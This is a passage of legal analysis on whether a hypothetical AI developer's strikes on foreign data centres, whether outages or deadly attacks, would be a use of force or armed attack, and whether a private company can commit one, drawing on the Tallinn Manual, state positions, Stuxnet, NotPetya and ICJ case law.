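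### What the Tallinn experts agreed on and where they split

Rule 68 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force to cyber operations. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that amounts to a use of force. Under Rule 71, whether a cyber operation is an armed attack also depends on its scale and effects.

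The experts agreed about the clearest cases. An operation that injures or kills people, or physically damages property, is a use of force unless the harm is trivial. An operation that kills or seriously injures a number of people, or does significant damage, is an armed attack. Stealing information is not an armed attack, nor is briefly interrupting a service that nobody urgently needs.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 reports that its experts disagreed about whether a cyber operation can be an armed attack if it has very serious consequences but causes no injury or physical damage. Their standard example was an operation that makes a major stock exchange crash. Some did not accept that financial loss could count as the necessary harm, while others thought a catastrophic crash would be enough. Some would also have counted severe but non-destructive effects on a country's critical infrastructure, such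 as its power or water supply.

The Charter's history favours the strict side. The drafters refused to extend the ban on force to economic pressure, and the preamble refers to "armed force". The broad side argues that the drafters could not have foreseen how much societies would depend on computers, and that courts presume that the meaning of general terms in a treaty of unlimited duration can change over time. On this view, a blackout has the same effect on a city whether saboteurs blow up a transformer or lock its controls. The strict side can reply that sanctions and bank runs may also endanger a state's security but are not treated as force.

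The strict reading fits existing law better, but it leaves unclear how to treat machines that are intact but no longer work. In the part of the manual on armed conflict, most of the experts treated loss of function as damage if restoring it required replacing physical components. If the same reasoning applied here, a chip that the developer's code had permanently disabled would count as damaged even without a visible mark, but a server that ran normally again after its owner restored a backup would not.

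Whether an outage counts as an armed attack could therefore depend on how it was caused. According to Mint's *Decoded*, damage to power distribution or cooling equipment can shut down a data centre whose servers are unharmed. The developer would cause physical damage if it burned out the cooling pumps, even if engineers replaced them within weeks, but not if it locked the operators out of their accounts for just as long.

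### The eight factors

Governments have not agreed on a definition of force in cyberspace, so the experts listed eight factors that they expected states to weigh. Schmitt, the manual's director, had proposed most of them in 1999. The Atlantic Council's *An Inconvenient or Irritating Truth* describes the list as an attempt to estimate how likely states are to call an operation a use of force. Because the factors only predict governments' judgments, a targeted state could not win its case by proving that the operation met five of the eight. The table applies them to the first two variants of the invented case.

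| Factor | Outage | Deadly strike |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: the scope, duration and intensity of the harm, and its effect on critical national interests | Weeks of lost computing, with no injuries | Deaths and ruined hardware |
| Immediacy: how quickly the consequences appear | Within minutes | Within minutes for the hardware; deaths may follow over days |
| Directness: how closely the consequences follow from the act | Close: the code stops the machines | Close for the hardware; looser for deaths that follow from a loss of power or hospital systems |
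| Invasiveness: how far the operation intrudes into the state's systems, especially secure ones | High, if the centres were well guarded | High, if the centres were well guarded |
| Measurability: how well anyone can identify and quantify the effects | Good: sites, hours and costs | Good for the hardware; each death needs a medical finding |
| Military character: links with military operations | None, unless the centres served armed forces | None, unless the centres served armed forces |
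| State involvement: how closely a state is connected with the operation | None, on the developer's account | None, on the developer's account |
| Presumptive legality: whether the act resembles things the law generally permits, such as propaganda, espionage or economic pressure | It is sabotage, which has no such presumption | It is sabotage, which has no such presumption |

The deadly strike would qualify as an armed attack on severity alone, since the experts considered more than trivial physical harm sufficient. The lack of any military or government connection would not change that.

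The outage is a harder case because it scores high on nearly every factor except severity. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) describes measurability as particularly challenging for cyber events, but it would be less of a problem here because the developer has published a list of the sites. But if a hacker emptied a bank's accounts in minutes, the theft would also score high on immediacy, directness, invasiveness and measurability, and would have no presumption of legality. Nobody would call that theft a use of force, so severity has to count the most.

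The severity of an outage depends largely on what the computers were doing. If the centres only trained new AI models, the struck state would lose research time, and perhaps a strategic lead, but its hospitals and banks would keep running. If they also ran payment systems and public services, losing the same number of servers would do much more harm. Permanence is not one of the factors, but duration is part of severity, so a reversible outage is not automatically excluded.

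### What governments have said

Governments broadly accept that a cyber operation is a use of force if its effects resemble those of a conventional attack. They differ over which other cyber operations, if any, qualify. Their statements in CCDCOE's collection date from 2012 to 2022, and some governments address armed attack separately.

Italy calls it controversial to count operations that merely cause a loss of functionality, but said in 2021 that societies' reliance on computers could justify doing so. Germany compares an operation's scale and effects with those of conventional force and said that the vast majority of malicious cyber operations fall short of that level. The United Kingdom requires effects the same as or similar to those of physical force. In 2012 Harold Koh, then legal adviser at the US State Department, gave only examples that would cause physical disasters, such as a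 nuclear meltdown or a dam opened above a populated area.

In 2019 the Netherlands said that a cyber operation with a very serious financial or economic impact might be a use of force. It was more cautious about armed attack, noting that there was no international consensus on whether operations with very serious but non-physical consequences qualify. A state relying on the Dutch position could therefore more easily call an outage an unlawful use of force than claim a right to respond with force.

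France accepts that an operation without physical effects may be a use of force, and would consider who was behind it, how deep the intrusion went, and what the target was. It has also said that an operation could be an armed attack if it caused considerable economic damage, or a failure of critical infrastructure that paralysed whole areas of the country's activity. This is one of the most useful statements for a state that has suffered an outage. But France also said that a use of force may fall short of an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible, and in the outage variant the servers work again after some weeks.

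Norway and Singapore also interpret "armed attack" broadly. Norway said in 2021 that an operation that severely disables a state's critical infrastructure may be an armed attack. The same year, Singapore gave the example of a sustained, long-term outage of its critical infrastructure. Either statement might cover the loss of a national payment system for a few weeks, but neither would clearly cover a halt in AI training of the same length.

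These statements concern hypothetical attacks. According to CCDCOE, as of 2021 no state that had suffered a non-destructive operation against its critical infrastructure had called it a use of force. In 2021 Brazil, which had wanted the broadest definition in 1945, cited the lack of precedents as a reason for caution in comparing cyber operations with conventional ones.

### Stuxnet, Estonia and NotPetya

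The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of physical damage caused by code. It reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of them. Reporters have attributed the operation to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted it.

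All the Tallinn experts considered Stuxnet a use of force. Some thought it also caused enough damage to be an armed attack, unless it was justified as self-defence against a future Iranian attack. Others were not persuaded. Nobody died, and the damage was confined to one plant, although that plant was central to Iran's nuclear programme. Iran did not claim at the UN that it had suffered an armed attack.

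The same disagreement would arise if the developer's code ruined AI chips but harmed nobody. If it destroyed 10,000 chips worth 30,000 dollars each, the victim state would lose 300 million dollars' worth of hardware and possibly the core of its national AI programme. It would have lost ten times as many machines as Iran did at Natanz, which would give it a stronger case on quantity, but it could still face the objection that an armed attack requires something worse than expensive broken equipment. That objection would matter less on the American view, because significant destruction would be enough for both thresholds.

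The Estonian attacks of 2007 are a better comparison for an outage. After the government moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, floods of internet traffic made the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers unavailable on and off for about three weeks. Estonia did not call this an armed attack, and the Tallinn experts later agreed that it was not one. NATO had no policy on the question then. According to the Congressional Research Service, NATO still does not define cyberattacks as clear military action, but the allies have said since 2014 that a cyber attack could lead them to invoke their mutual defence clause, which they would decide case by case.

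NotPetya caused far more disruption than Estonia had suffered. In June 2017, attackers hid this malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It permanently scrambled the data on infected computers and spread far beyond Ukraine, halting container terminals run by the Danish shipping company Maersk and production at the American drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at about ten billion dollars. In 2018 the United States, the United Kingdom and other governments publicly blamed the Russian military. They condemned the attack and threatened consequences, but did not call it an armed attack.

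An outage that cost one state 600 million dollars would do about 6 per cent of the damage NotPetya did. If governments did not treat NotPetya as an armed attack, it would be hard to argue that the outage was one. The precedent is not conclusive, because governments have reasons to avoid the term that have little to do with law. A government that says it has suffered an armed attack comes under pressure to respond and sets a standard that others could apply to its own hackers. NotPetya's costs were also spread over many countries, while the developer's strike might concentrate its costs in one industry.

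### Physical attacks on data centres

UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* identifies Iran's strikes in the Gulf on 1 March 2026 as the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres. Iranian drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) reported structural damage and loss of power, and Mint reported water damage from fire-suppression systems. In September Amazon said it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, although most customers had resumed operations elsewhere.

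Russia and Ukraine then struck each other's data centres. A Russian drone hit one in Kyiv and killed four people, and the wider campaign cut off about 100,000 households, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. Russia said Ukrainian military intelligence used the site, while Ukraine's foreign minister called it civilian infrastructure. In October Ukrainian drones hit three of the six large data centres of Yandex, the Russian internet company. The outages affected taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors, according to DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), an analysis by a research group on digital economic security.

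A drone strike is clearly a use of force, and these countries were already at war, so the attacks did not test the threshold of armed attack. Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes expressly leaves Articles 2(4) and 51 aside, and Milanovic and Schmitt discuss the Russian and Ukrainian strikes in terms of military objectives. The attacks still provide a physical comparison for the scale and effects test. The deadly strike closely resembles them because it also leaves ruined equipment and deaths. An outage shares only some of their consequences, such as failed payments and unavailable services.

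The comparison also shows a limit of judging by effects. If a drone missed the data centre and exploded in an empty car park, most lawyers would still call it a use of force, even if it damaged only the tarmac, but an outage costing hundreds of millions might not qualify. The law has traditionally treated weapons, but not yet code, as dangerous in themselves.

Equally powerful strikes can also have very different effects. DIESL reports that Ukraine moved critical government and banking workloads abroad in 2022, whereas Russia's policies and Western sanctions have concentrated Russian workloads in domestic data centres. A strike might therefore only inconvenience a state with good backups but deprive another of essential services. The right of self-defence exists to stop serious harm, so a state that can switch to other servers has less need of it, even though this seems to penalise careful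 governments.

The damage may also reach a country that was not the target. DIESL's data suggest that organisations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova use Yandex's mail and domain services. If the developer's strike on one country's centres disabled hospitals in another, most of the Tallinn experts would allow the second state to treat the strike as an armed attack, provided the effects there were grave enough. A state could not rely on the gravity of harm in another country to treat its own outage as an armed attack.

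### Critical infrastructure labels

The United Kingdom counts data centres as critical national infrastructure and plans to designate them as essential services. Kurosaki cites an American executive order of June 2026 that directs federal agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of AI systems as critical infrastructure. A state whose data centres were struck would probably cite such measures to argue that the strike was more serious than one on ordinary company property.

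Designating an industry as critical infrastructure mainly affects domestic law, where it obliges operators to manage risks and report incidents. EJIL: Talk! suggests that it may also influence how international rules on sovereignty apply. It is much harder to argue that designation can make a cyber operation an armed attack. A government cannot enlarge its right to use force against other countries by adding an industry to a list, because any state could then do the same for its banks, film studios or football clubs. In wartime, terms such as "critical" have no legal bearing on whether a building is a lawful target, as Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains.

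Designating data centres as critical infrastructure can still serve as evidence. Estonia cited an operation against critical infrastructure that results in serious damage, injury or death as an example of force, and France would consider the nature of the target. A government that designated its data centres years before the strike could use this to show that it depended on them. The attacker would also find it harder to claim that it had not foreseen wider harm, since the government had publicly announced that essential services relied on these sites. But if nothing beyond AI training stopped, the designation would be evidence only of harm that might have happened.

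### Unintended deaths

The developer might say that it meant to stop machines, not to kill anyone. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that intention does not matter in deciding whether an operation is an armed attack. They counted all reasonably foreseeable consequences, such as illness caused by an operation against a water purification plant. Germany also counts deaths that a cyber operation causes indirectly.

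The 2003 judgment on the oil platforms gives the attacker an argument. The Court noted that a missile that hit an American-flagged tanker was fired from too far away for Iran to have aimed it at that ship, and that nobody had shown that Iran laid its mines specifically against the United States. Some lawyers conclude that an armed attack requires an intention to harm the state that claims self-defence. Even on that view, the developer's case is weak, because it deliberately chose the data centres and published the list, although it did not intend the deaths.

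Whether the deaths were foreseeable would depend on what the data centres were used for. Anyone who disables a large cloud facility should expect that its customers might include hospitals. If the developer attacked a site used only for training, and an unknown fault in the electricity grid then spread to a hospital, the deaths would be much harder to attribute to the operation.

Proof of causation may be the greater obstacle. In September 2020 ransomware disabled systems at the university hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a seriously ill woman to another city, where she died. Prosecutors investigated a possible homicide but could not establish that the delay in treating her had caused her death. A state whose hospitals were attacked would have the same difficulty proving the cause of each death, although a rise in deaths across many hospitals would be more convincing than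 a single case.

If the state proved two deaths, the operation would be a use of force but not clearly an armed attack, since the experts spoke of a number of people and the Eritrea-Ethiopia commission did not regard every fatal clash as an armed attack. Dozens of deaths would leave much less room for argument. The hypothetical deadly strike also ruined hardware, so the struck state could rely on the combined harm even if it could connect only some of the deaths to the attack.

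### Adding small disruptions together

The developer disabled several data centres, and a state that was hit might argue that the attacks together amount to an armed attack even if none would qualify alone. Lawyers call this the accumulation of events. The Court has never clearly accepted or rejected the argument. In the Nicaragua case it considered whether border incursions amounted to an armed attack "singly or collectively", and said that it knew too little about them to decide. In 2003 it found that the incidents the United States relied on did not qualify "even taken cumulatively", which suggests that a more serious series might qualify.

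The Tallinn experts would count related incidents together as one armed attack if the same attacker, or attackers acting together, carried them out and they jointly had the necessary scale. France and Singapore have taken similar positions. In 2021 the NATO allies said that significant malicious cumulative cyber activities might, in some circumstances, amount to an armed attack. In the invented case, the incidents would easily count as related, because one company claimed them all and gave one reason for them.

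Adding attacks together can make up for insufficient scale, but not for the wrong kind of effect. If only physical harm counts, ten outages without physical harm are no closer to an armed attack than one. On the broad view, the number of outages would matter, because there might be enough spare capacity to cover the loss of one centre, while the loss of ten could bring down essential services. Adding sites together could matter for physical damage on either view, since a thousand ruined chips at each of ten sites would be one loss of 10,000.

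A state can add up only the harm it has suffered itself. If the developer disabled one centre in each of ten countries, each government could complain of only one incident, although any that had suffered an armed attack could ask the others for help. Older incidents raise another problem, because a state that responds to a series of finished attacks may be punishing the attacker instead of defending itself.

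The developer's warning that it will strike again does not make the first strike graver. Under Rule 70, threatening a cyber operation is an unlawful threat of force if carrying it out would be an unlawful use of force. Japan defines a threat of force as a state indicating that it will use force unless others accept its demands, so a government that said it would destroy any rebuilt data centre would meet that definition. A threat to cause another outage would qualify only if an outage counts as force. Neither threat is itself an armed attack, and whether a state may act before the second strike depends on how imminent that strike is.

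The table gives the likely result for each variant, assuming that a state carried out the operation. Only injury, death and physical damage count on the strict view, but severe disruption of essential services may also count on the broad view.

| Variant | Strict view | Broad view |
|---|---|---|
| Outage; the machines recover and nobody is hurt | Not a use of force, so not an armed attack | Possibly a use of force; an armed attack only if essential services fail on a large scale |
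| Hardware ruined, nobody hurt | A use of force; experts would disagree about armed attack, as with Stuxnet | A use of force; an armed attack if the loss also cripples essential services |
| Deadly strike | A use of force; an armed attack if the deaths or the damage are substantial | A use of force; an armed attack more readily, because lost services also count |
| Warning after an outage | A threat of a further outage is not a threat of force | Possibly a threat of force, but not an armed attack |
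| Warning after a deadly strike | A threat of force; the first strike may already be an armed attack | A threat of force; the first strike is probably already an armed attack |

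## Whether a private actor can commit an armed attack

If a private company disabled a state's data centres, the state may not have the right to respond with force, even if the strike were deadly, because lawyers disagree about whether anyone except a state can commit an armed attack. Article 51 of the UN Charter covers an armed attack "against a Member of the United Nations", so the victim must be a state, but it does not specify who the attacker must be.

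On the restrictive reading, only a state can commit an armed attack, either with its own forces or through private actors whose acts the law attributes to it. On the permissive reading, anyone can commit one if the attack is grave enough. *Dilution of Self-Defence and its Discontents* (O'Connell, Tams and Tladi, 2019) introduces a book in which O'Connell and Tladi argue that a state must be behind the attack, while Tams argues that it need not be.

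### The restrictive reading

The restrictive argument starts from the premise that the Charter is a treaty between states. The Charter's ban on force binds only states, and self-defence is an exception to that ban. Proponents infer that an armed attack must itself be a grave breach of the ban, which only a state can commit.

That inference is the weakest point of the argument. The exception has to excuse the defending state's use of force on another state's territory, and it could do this whoever carried out the attack. Supporters need a further reason for requiring the attacker to be a state, and they have two.

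Ago, the International Law Commission's former rapporteur, held that force in self-defence is lawful only because it responds to an unlawful act. A company cannot breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, so on Ago's view its attack cannot make it lawful to use force in response.

The other reason concerns the state where the response takes place. In *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* (O'Connell, Tams and Tladi, 2019), Tams calls the difficulty "asymmetry". The defending state wants to strike a private group but must justify using force against the state that hosts it. Those who read Article 51 restrictively conclude that the host state must have done something to lose the protection of the ban on force, and the only such act they find in the article is an armed attack.

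Tladi also stresses that the Charter places self-defence within a system of collective security, in which the Security Council has the main responsibility for dealing with threats to peace. O'Connell argues that the ban on force is a peremptory rule, which states cannot contract out of, so later practice cannot loosen it. In 2016 more than 240 international lawyers and professors signed a plea warning that self-defence could become an alibi for military operations around the world.

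The Rio Treaty, the mutual defence pact that American states concluded in 1947, gives the restrictive view some historical support. It covers an armed attack "by any State" and refers to Article 51, which suggests that its drafters saw self-defence as a matter between states. But it also shows that drafters could expressly limit the attacker to a state when they wanted to, and the Charter's drafters had not done so.

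### Sending armed bands and supplying arms

Under the restrictive reading, a state that sends private fighters to attack another state is itself the attacker. Article 3(g) of the UN General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression covers a state's "sending" of armed bands, groups, irregulars or mercenaries against another state, if their acts are as grave as an armed attack by regular forces. It also covers a state's "substantial involvement therein". In the 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice treated this text as customary law and used it to define an armed attack.

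The United States argued in that case that it was defending Nicaragua's neighbours. It accused Nicaragua of giving guerrillas in those countries weapons, money, training, safe havens and command facilities. The American claim of self-defence failed because the Court did not count such support as an armed attack. The Court drew a similar distinction about American support for the contras, holding that arming and training them was a use of force but merely funding them was unlawful intervention.

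Two judges objected. Judge Schwebel thought that Nicaragua's help to the Salvadoran rebels, taken as a whole, amounted to substantial involvement. Judge Jennings wrote that logistical support may be crucial to an attack. If a state can provide both logistical and other support without giving rise to a right of self-defence, he argued, it is hard to see what would give rise to one short of an attack by the state's own forces.

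Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, argues that the Court made the phrase "substantial involvement" redundant. On the Court's approach, a state seems to be substantially involved only if the group is in effect its organ or under its effective control, and the words about sending would usually cover those cases already. The drafters had replaced the narrower phrase "open and active participation" with this one, which, according to Tsagourias, shows that they wanted to include passive support, even toleration.

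This dispute would matter if a government helped a developer. Suppose the home state gave the company computing power and the locations of foreign data centres, knowing that it meant to disable them, but left the company to decide on and carry out the operation. Under the Nicaragua judgment, the home state would probably not have committed an armed attack, though it might have used force unlawfully. On Schwebel's approach, it might well have committed one. On Tsagourias's reading of the drafting history, tolerating the plan might be enough. Courts have followed the narrow approach in Nicaragua, so a target state could not safely rely on the wider ones.

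### The Wall opinion and Congo v. Uganda

In July 2004 the Court gave an advisory opinion on the barrier that Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. Israel had argued that the barrier was self-defence against Palestinian attacks. The Court described Article 51 as recognising the right of self-defence in the case of an armed attack "by one State against another State", and noted that Israel did not attribute the attacks to a foreign state. It concluded that the article was not relevant to the case.

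This is the clearest judicial support for the restrictive reading, but the Court also reasoned that the attacks came from territory Israel controlled and so differed from the situation the Security Council had addressed after September 2001. It is unclear why the Court needed this second reason if private attacks could never count as armed attacks. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, therefore calls the passage ambiguous.

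Congo v. Uganda, decided in December 2005, was also inconclusive. Uganda had sent troops into the Democratic Republic of the Congo and claimed self-defence against rebels based in the east of the country. The Court found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved in the rebels' attacks. Because the attacks were not attributable to the Congo, Uganda had no right of self-defence against it. The Court then said it did not need to decide whether states may defend themselves against large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

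The two statements are compatible if the Court was considering only force directed against the Congo itself. Uganda had gone well beyond rebel camps near the border. According to the American Society of International Law, the Court observed that taking airports and towns many hundreds of kilometres away would not seem proportionate to the cross-border raids. A state that used force only against the attackers could argue that the judgment did not cover its case. But the burden would be on that state, because the Court has never upheld a claim of self-defence against a private group acting alone.

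### The permissive reading and 11 September 2001

The argument that a private actor can commit an armed attack starts from the text of Article 51. Judge Higgins wrote in the Wall case that nothing in that text limits self-defence to attacks by states, and Judge Buergenthal, who voted against the Court's main conclusions, made the same point. Higgins attributed the limit to the Nicaragua judgment and accepted, with reservations, that it was the law as it then stood.

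Much of the argument depends on the reaction to Al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States. On 12 September 2001 the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in the preamble to Resolution 1368, and it reaffirmed the right in Resolution 1373 on 28 September. NATO agreed on 12 September that its mutual defence clause, Article 5, would apply if the attacks had been directed from abroad, and confirmed on 2 October that it applied. NATO had never invoked the clause before. The Organization of American States called a meeting under the Rio Treaty, even though that treaty refers to attacks by a state.

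Critics reply that the resolutions mention self-defence without stating that it applied to Al-Qaeda or to strikes in Afghanistan. They also attribute other governments' silence about the invasion to political tact towards a country that had recently been attacked. They are right about the wording of the resolutions, but it is hard to see why the Council would mention the right of self-defence the day after the attacks if it thought the right irrelevant. NATO's decision is stronger evidence, because the allies expressly relied on Article 5, which applies only to an armed attack.

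The American account is less clear about who the attacker was. In its letter to the Security Council in October 2001, the United States accused the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, of letting Al-Qaeda use the country as a base. Some scholars read the episode as making the Taliban responsible for the attack because of this "harbouring", which would loosen the required link between state and group but still require one. Others read it as treating Al-Qaeda alone as the attacker, which would mean that a private group can commit an armed attack without a state being responsible.

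The difference matters for the developer's home state because, under a harbouring rule, a government that refused to arrest the company's leaders might become a lawful target, as the Taliban did. Tsagourias considers it unsettled whether such a rule exists, and notes that in later campaigns governments usually said they were acting against the group, not its host. The coalition that bombed Daesh (Islamic State) in Syria did so. The Taliban precedent is therefore a poor basis for attacking a home state that merely fails to prosecute a company.

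In 2005 two judges called on the Court to take account of these developments. Judge Simma accepted that the restrictive reading might have been the law for a long time, but thought it urgently needed to be reconsidered after the 2001 resolutions. Kooijmans, in *Separate opinion of Judge Kooijmans* (2005), agreed with the majority that the Congo was not responsible for the rebels' attacks, but held that Uganda was still entitled to defend itself against the rebels. In his view Uganda's actions stopped being necessary and proportionate after 1 September 1998, less than four weeks into the campaign.

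Both judges had in mind regions where the government had almost no authority. Their reasoning fits the Congo's eastern border much better than a company's headquarters in a country with working police and courts. It could still support a claim against the developer, but only by dropping the condition that the government has almost no authority, which made the claim look most reasonable.

Governments remain divided on whether a private actor can commit an armed attack. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) lists letters to the UN from more than a dozen governments that claimed self-defence against groups such as Al-Qaeda and Daesh, and concludes that states may defend themselves against a private attack from abroad. Italy and Poland have said that this right extends to cyber attacks. Brazil, however, holds that an armed attack must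 have a state behind it, as does the African Union in its 2024 position on cyberspace. France also requires a state but treats Daesh as a "quasi-State", which allowed it to join the campaign in Syria without accepting that private actors in general can commit armed attacks.

Tams doubts that the law suddenly changed in 2001. He cites Greece's 1946 complaint to the UN about foreign support for insurgents, French raids on Algerian fighters in Tunisia in the late 1950s, and Israeli strikes on Palestinian groups throughout the Cold War. He concludes that the old law was uncertain, so less practice is needed to confirm the permissive reading than to displace a clear rule. He is persuasive that the law was uncertain, but uncertainty does not favour either reading, and many of those earlier operations drew condemnation.

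### Self-defence as an independent right

Tsagourias tries to avoid the argument about practice by asking what kind of rule self-defence is. He distinguishes the right to use force from the excuse a defending state may need for harming others in the process.

In his account, Article 51 is a primary rule that gives states a right of self-defence directly, independent of the ban on force in Article 2(4). The right is older than the ban, since states claimed self-defence against private raiders long before 1945. The Charter's drafters put Article 51 in Chapter VII, on threats to peace, and Article 2(4) in Chapter I. He adds that the Court examines a claim of self-defence on its own conditions and considers the ban only if the claim fails.

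Contrary to what Ago's view implies, self-defence is not a punishment for breaking the ban on the use of force. If it were, a state could not act against an imminent attack, because no one would have broken the ban yet, and any unlawful use of force, however small, would justify self-defence. Tsagourias defines an armed attack factually, as a grave use of force. A drone strike that destroys a power station has the same effect whoever sent the drone, so the attacker's legal status cannot determine whether an armed attack has occurred.

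The defending state may then use force against the attacker. If the attacker is a private group in another country, the response may violate that country's sovereignty. Tsagourias excuses this violation under Article 21 of the 2001 Articles on state responsibility, under which an act is not wrongful if it is a lawful measure of self-defence. His argument would let a state strike the developer's facilities without claiming that the home state had attacked anyone.

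The opening words of Article 51, "Nothing in the present Charter shall impair" the right of self-defence, count against his account. They make most sense if another part of the Charter might otherwise impair that right, and the ban on force is the obvious candidate. The Court's method is also less consistent than he suggests. In the Nicaragua case it found that American attacks infringed the ban unless something justified them, and only then considered self-defence, which is how a court would treat an exception.

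A larger objection is that bombing a company's buildings uses force on the host state's territory, which may breach the ban on force as well as the host's sovereignty. Tsagourias replies that the defending state has no hostile intent towards the host, and that host states have mostly complained of violated sovereignty. But Tams reports that on the dominant view the ban applies whatever the motive. If it applies, Article 21 may not excuse the bombing, because the Articles do not excuse breaches of peremptory rules. Tsagourias answers that only the ban on aggression is clearly peremptory, but many lawyers, including O'Connell, also treat the ban on force as peremptory.

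The International Law Commission also left open whether self-defence excuses harm to a state other than the attacker. Tsagourias has to extend Article 21 to such states because the host is one of them. His argument therefore explains well why a victim should have rights against a private attacker, but much less well why an uninvolved country should have to bear the response. The only limit it sets on who may count as an attacker is the gravity of the harm, so a single hacker could trigger the right to use force.

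### Whether a company fits

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* records the same disagreement in its commentary on Rule 71. Most of the experts thought that practice since 2001 had established a right of self-defence against sufficiently grave cyber operations by private actors, such as terrorist or rebel groups, even without state involvement. A minority disagreed. The majority were unsure how organised a group has to be, and split over whether one individual could commit an armed attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* attributes the rules it carried over from 2013, including this one, to the first group of experts, so these views do not take account of later statements such as the African Union's.

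*Beyond State-Centrism* (Schmitt and Watts, 2016) includes private companies among the non-state actors whose cyber operations it discusses, and rejects the restrictive reading. It does not address whether a company should count in the same way as Al-Qaeda. The answer depends on which argument for the permissive reading one accepts. There is no reason to exclude companies if the text of Article 51 is decisive, as it is for Higgins and Tsagourias. But if the right of self-defence has grown out of practice, as the Tallinn majority thought, it may extend only as far as that practice does.

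According to Graham, that practice has involved organised groups capable of sustained violence, such as Al-Qaeda, Daesh, Hamas and Hezbollah. These groups also controlled territory or had considerable autonomy from the state where they were based. A developer is at least as well organised, with managers who can order an operation and staff who carry it out. It has no armed wing, but the Court said in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the Charter's rules apply whatever weapon is used. A company that could disable data centres once could probably do so again, so it may also be capable of sustained attacks.

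The difference is autonomy, because the developer holds no territory and its home state can send police to its offices, freeze its accounts and cut off its electricity. Governments have mostly used self-defence in places where ordinary law enforcement had failed. A state that had been attacked would be asking them to extend it to a place where nobody had yet tried law enforcement. Graham's manual defines a non-state actor as any person or group outside the state, which would not exclude a company, but no government has claimed self-defence against an ordinary business.

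A private actor's attack should be able to count as an armed attack even if the actor has no political aim. Article 51 does not require one, and people in a hospital are in the same danger whether the attacker wants to establish a caliphate or gain a larger share of the AI market. The African Union's 2005 defence pact mentions transnational criminal groups in its definition of aggression. Pirates act for private ends and the law treats them differently, but Tams links their separate rules to where they operate, which is outside any state's jurisdiction and mainly on the high seas. The developer also has something close to a political aim, because it wants to stop other countries' companies from building certain kinds of AI.

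Motive still affects how governments will probably react. They generally treat attacks for money as crime, even serious ones, as the United States did with the gang that hit its fuel pipeline in 2021. A developer that says it acted to protect humanity might attract some sympathy, but an armed attack would still be an armed attack. Its stated reasons would also be evidence of whether it meant to attack again.

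On any reading, the attack must come from abroad. Under the rule in Graham's manual, it is enough that someone instigates, directs or conducts it from another country. If the developer's managers directed the strike from the home state through servers rented next door to the target, the attack would meet this requirement. If a local subsidiary planned and launched it without the parent company's knowledge, it would be a domestic crime.

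### What each reading implies for the developer

Suppose the deadly strike kills 200 people and destroys several data centres, and the home state's officials knew nothing about it. On the restrictive reading, nobody has committed an armed attack. The struck states therefore have no right of self-defence against either the home state or the company, although they would have had one if a foreign air force had caused the same damage. They could ask the Security Council to act, since it can respond to threats to peace whoever causes them, but any permanent member could veto action.

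On the permissive reading, the company has committed an armed attack, and the states it struck have a right to defend themselves against it. That right does not extend to attacking the home state's army or ministries. It also does not by itself allow an operation on the home state's territory, which must meet separate conditions.

| View of who can attack | What a struck state must show after a deadly strike | Attacker |
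|---|---|---|
| Restrictive, on the Court's approach | The home state sent the company, or the company acted on its behalf | The home state |
| Restrictive, with a wider view of "substantial involvement" | The home state gave important help, or perhaps knowingly tolerated the plan | The home state |
| Permissive, based on practice since 2001 | The company resembles the armed groups against which states have claimed self-defence | The company |
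| Permissive, based on the text or on Tsagourias's argument | The strike was grave enough and came from abroad | The company |

The permissive reading removes the requirement that the attacker be a state, but the attack must still be sufficiently grave. A state whose computers only stopped working for a few weeks would therefore have to establish two disputed points, that non-physical harm can be grave enough and that a private actor can commit an armed attack. France might accept the first but would normally reject the second.

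Considerable state practice now supports the permissive reading for terrorist groups, though the Court has not endorsed it. The case is much weaker for a company in a well-governed country. After a deadly strike, the victim state could make a respectable legal argument for self-defence against the developer, but it would be the first state to do so, and the home state, the African Union and Brazil would probably reject it. A cautious government would look for evidence of official involvement before relying on this argument. If it found that the home state's ministers had ordered the strike, the dispute about private attackers would no longer matter, because both readings would treat the home state as the attacker.

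## The "unwilling or unable" test for force on another state's territory

Even if a victim state convinces others that the developer itself committed an armed attack, the company's offices and servers are in a state that attacked nobody, and the UN Charter protects that state's territory against force. The home state could consent to an operation there, or the Security Council could authorise one. Governments with neither consent nor authorisation often rely on the "unwilling or unable" test, which would let a victim state use force against a private attacker in another country if the government there will not or cannot stop the attacker. Lawyers dispute whether the test is law, and no government has yet applied it to an ordinary company.

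### The test and its two limbs

Deeks (2012), a former State Department lawyer, set out the test step by step in *Unwilling or Unable*. In Deeks's account, the test applies when a state has suffered an armed attack by a group based in another country and has concluded that it needs force to deal with the continuing threat. Before using force there without the host state's consent, the victim state must find out whether the host is willing and able to deal with the threat itself. If the host is both, the victim may not use force there. If the host is unwilling or unable, the victim may use whatever force is necessary and proportionate to suppress the group.

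An unwilling host state has the means to stop the group but chooses not to, perhaps out of sympathy or because the group is useful. An unable host may be doing its best but have too few soldiers or no control over the area. In December 2016 the US government gave an example of each, saying that inability is plainest where a state has lost or abandoned effective control over the area the group operates from, and that unwillingness might be shown by a state that colludes with or harbours a terrorist organisation and refuses to address the threat. Brunnée and Toope (2018) point out in *Are Powerful States Willing but Unable to Change International Law?* that both examples are much narrower than the test.

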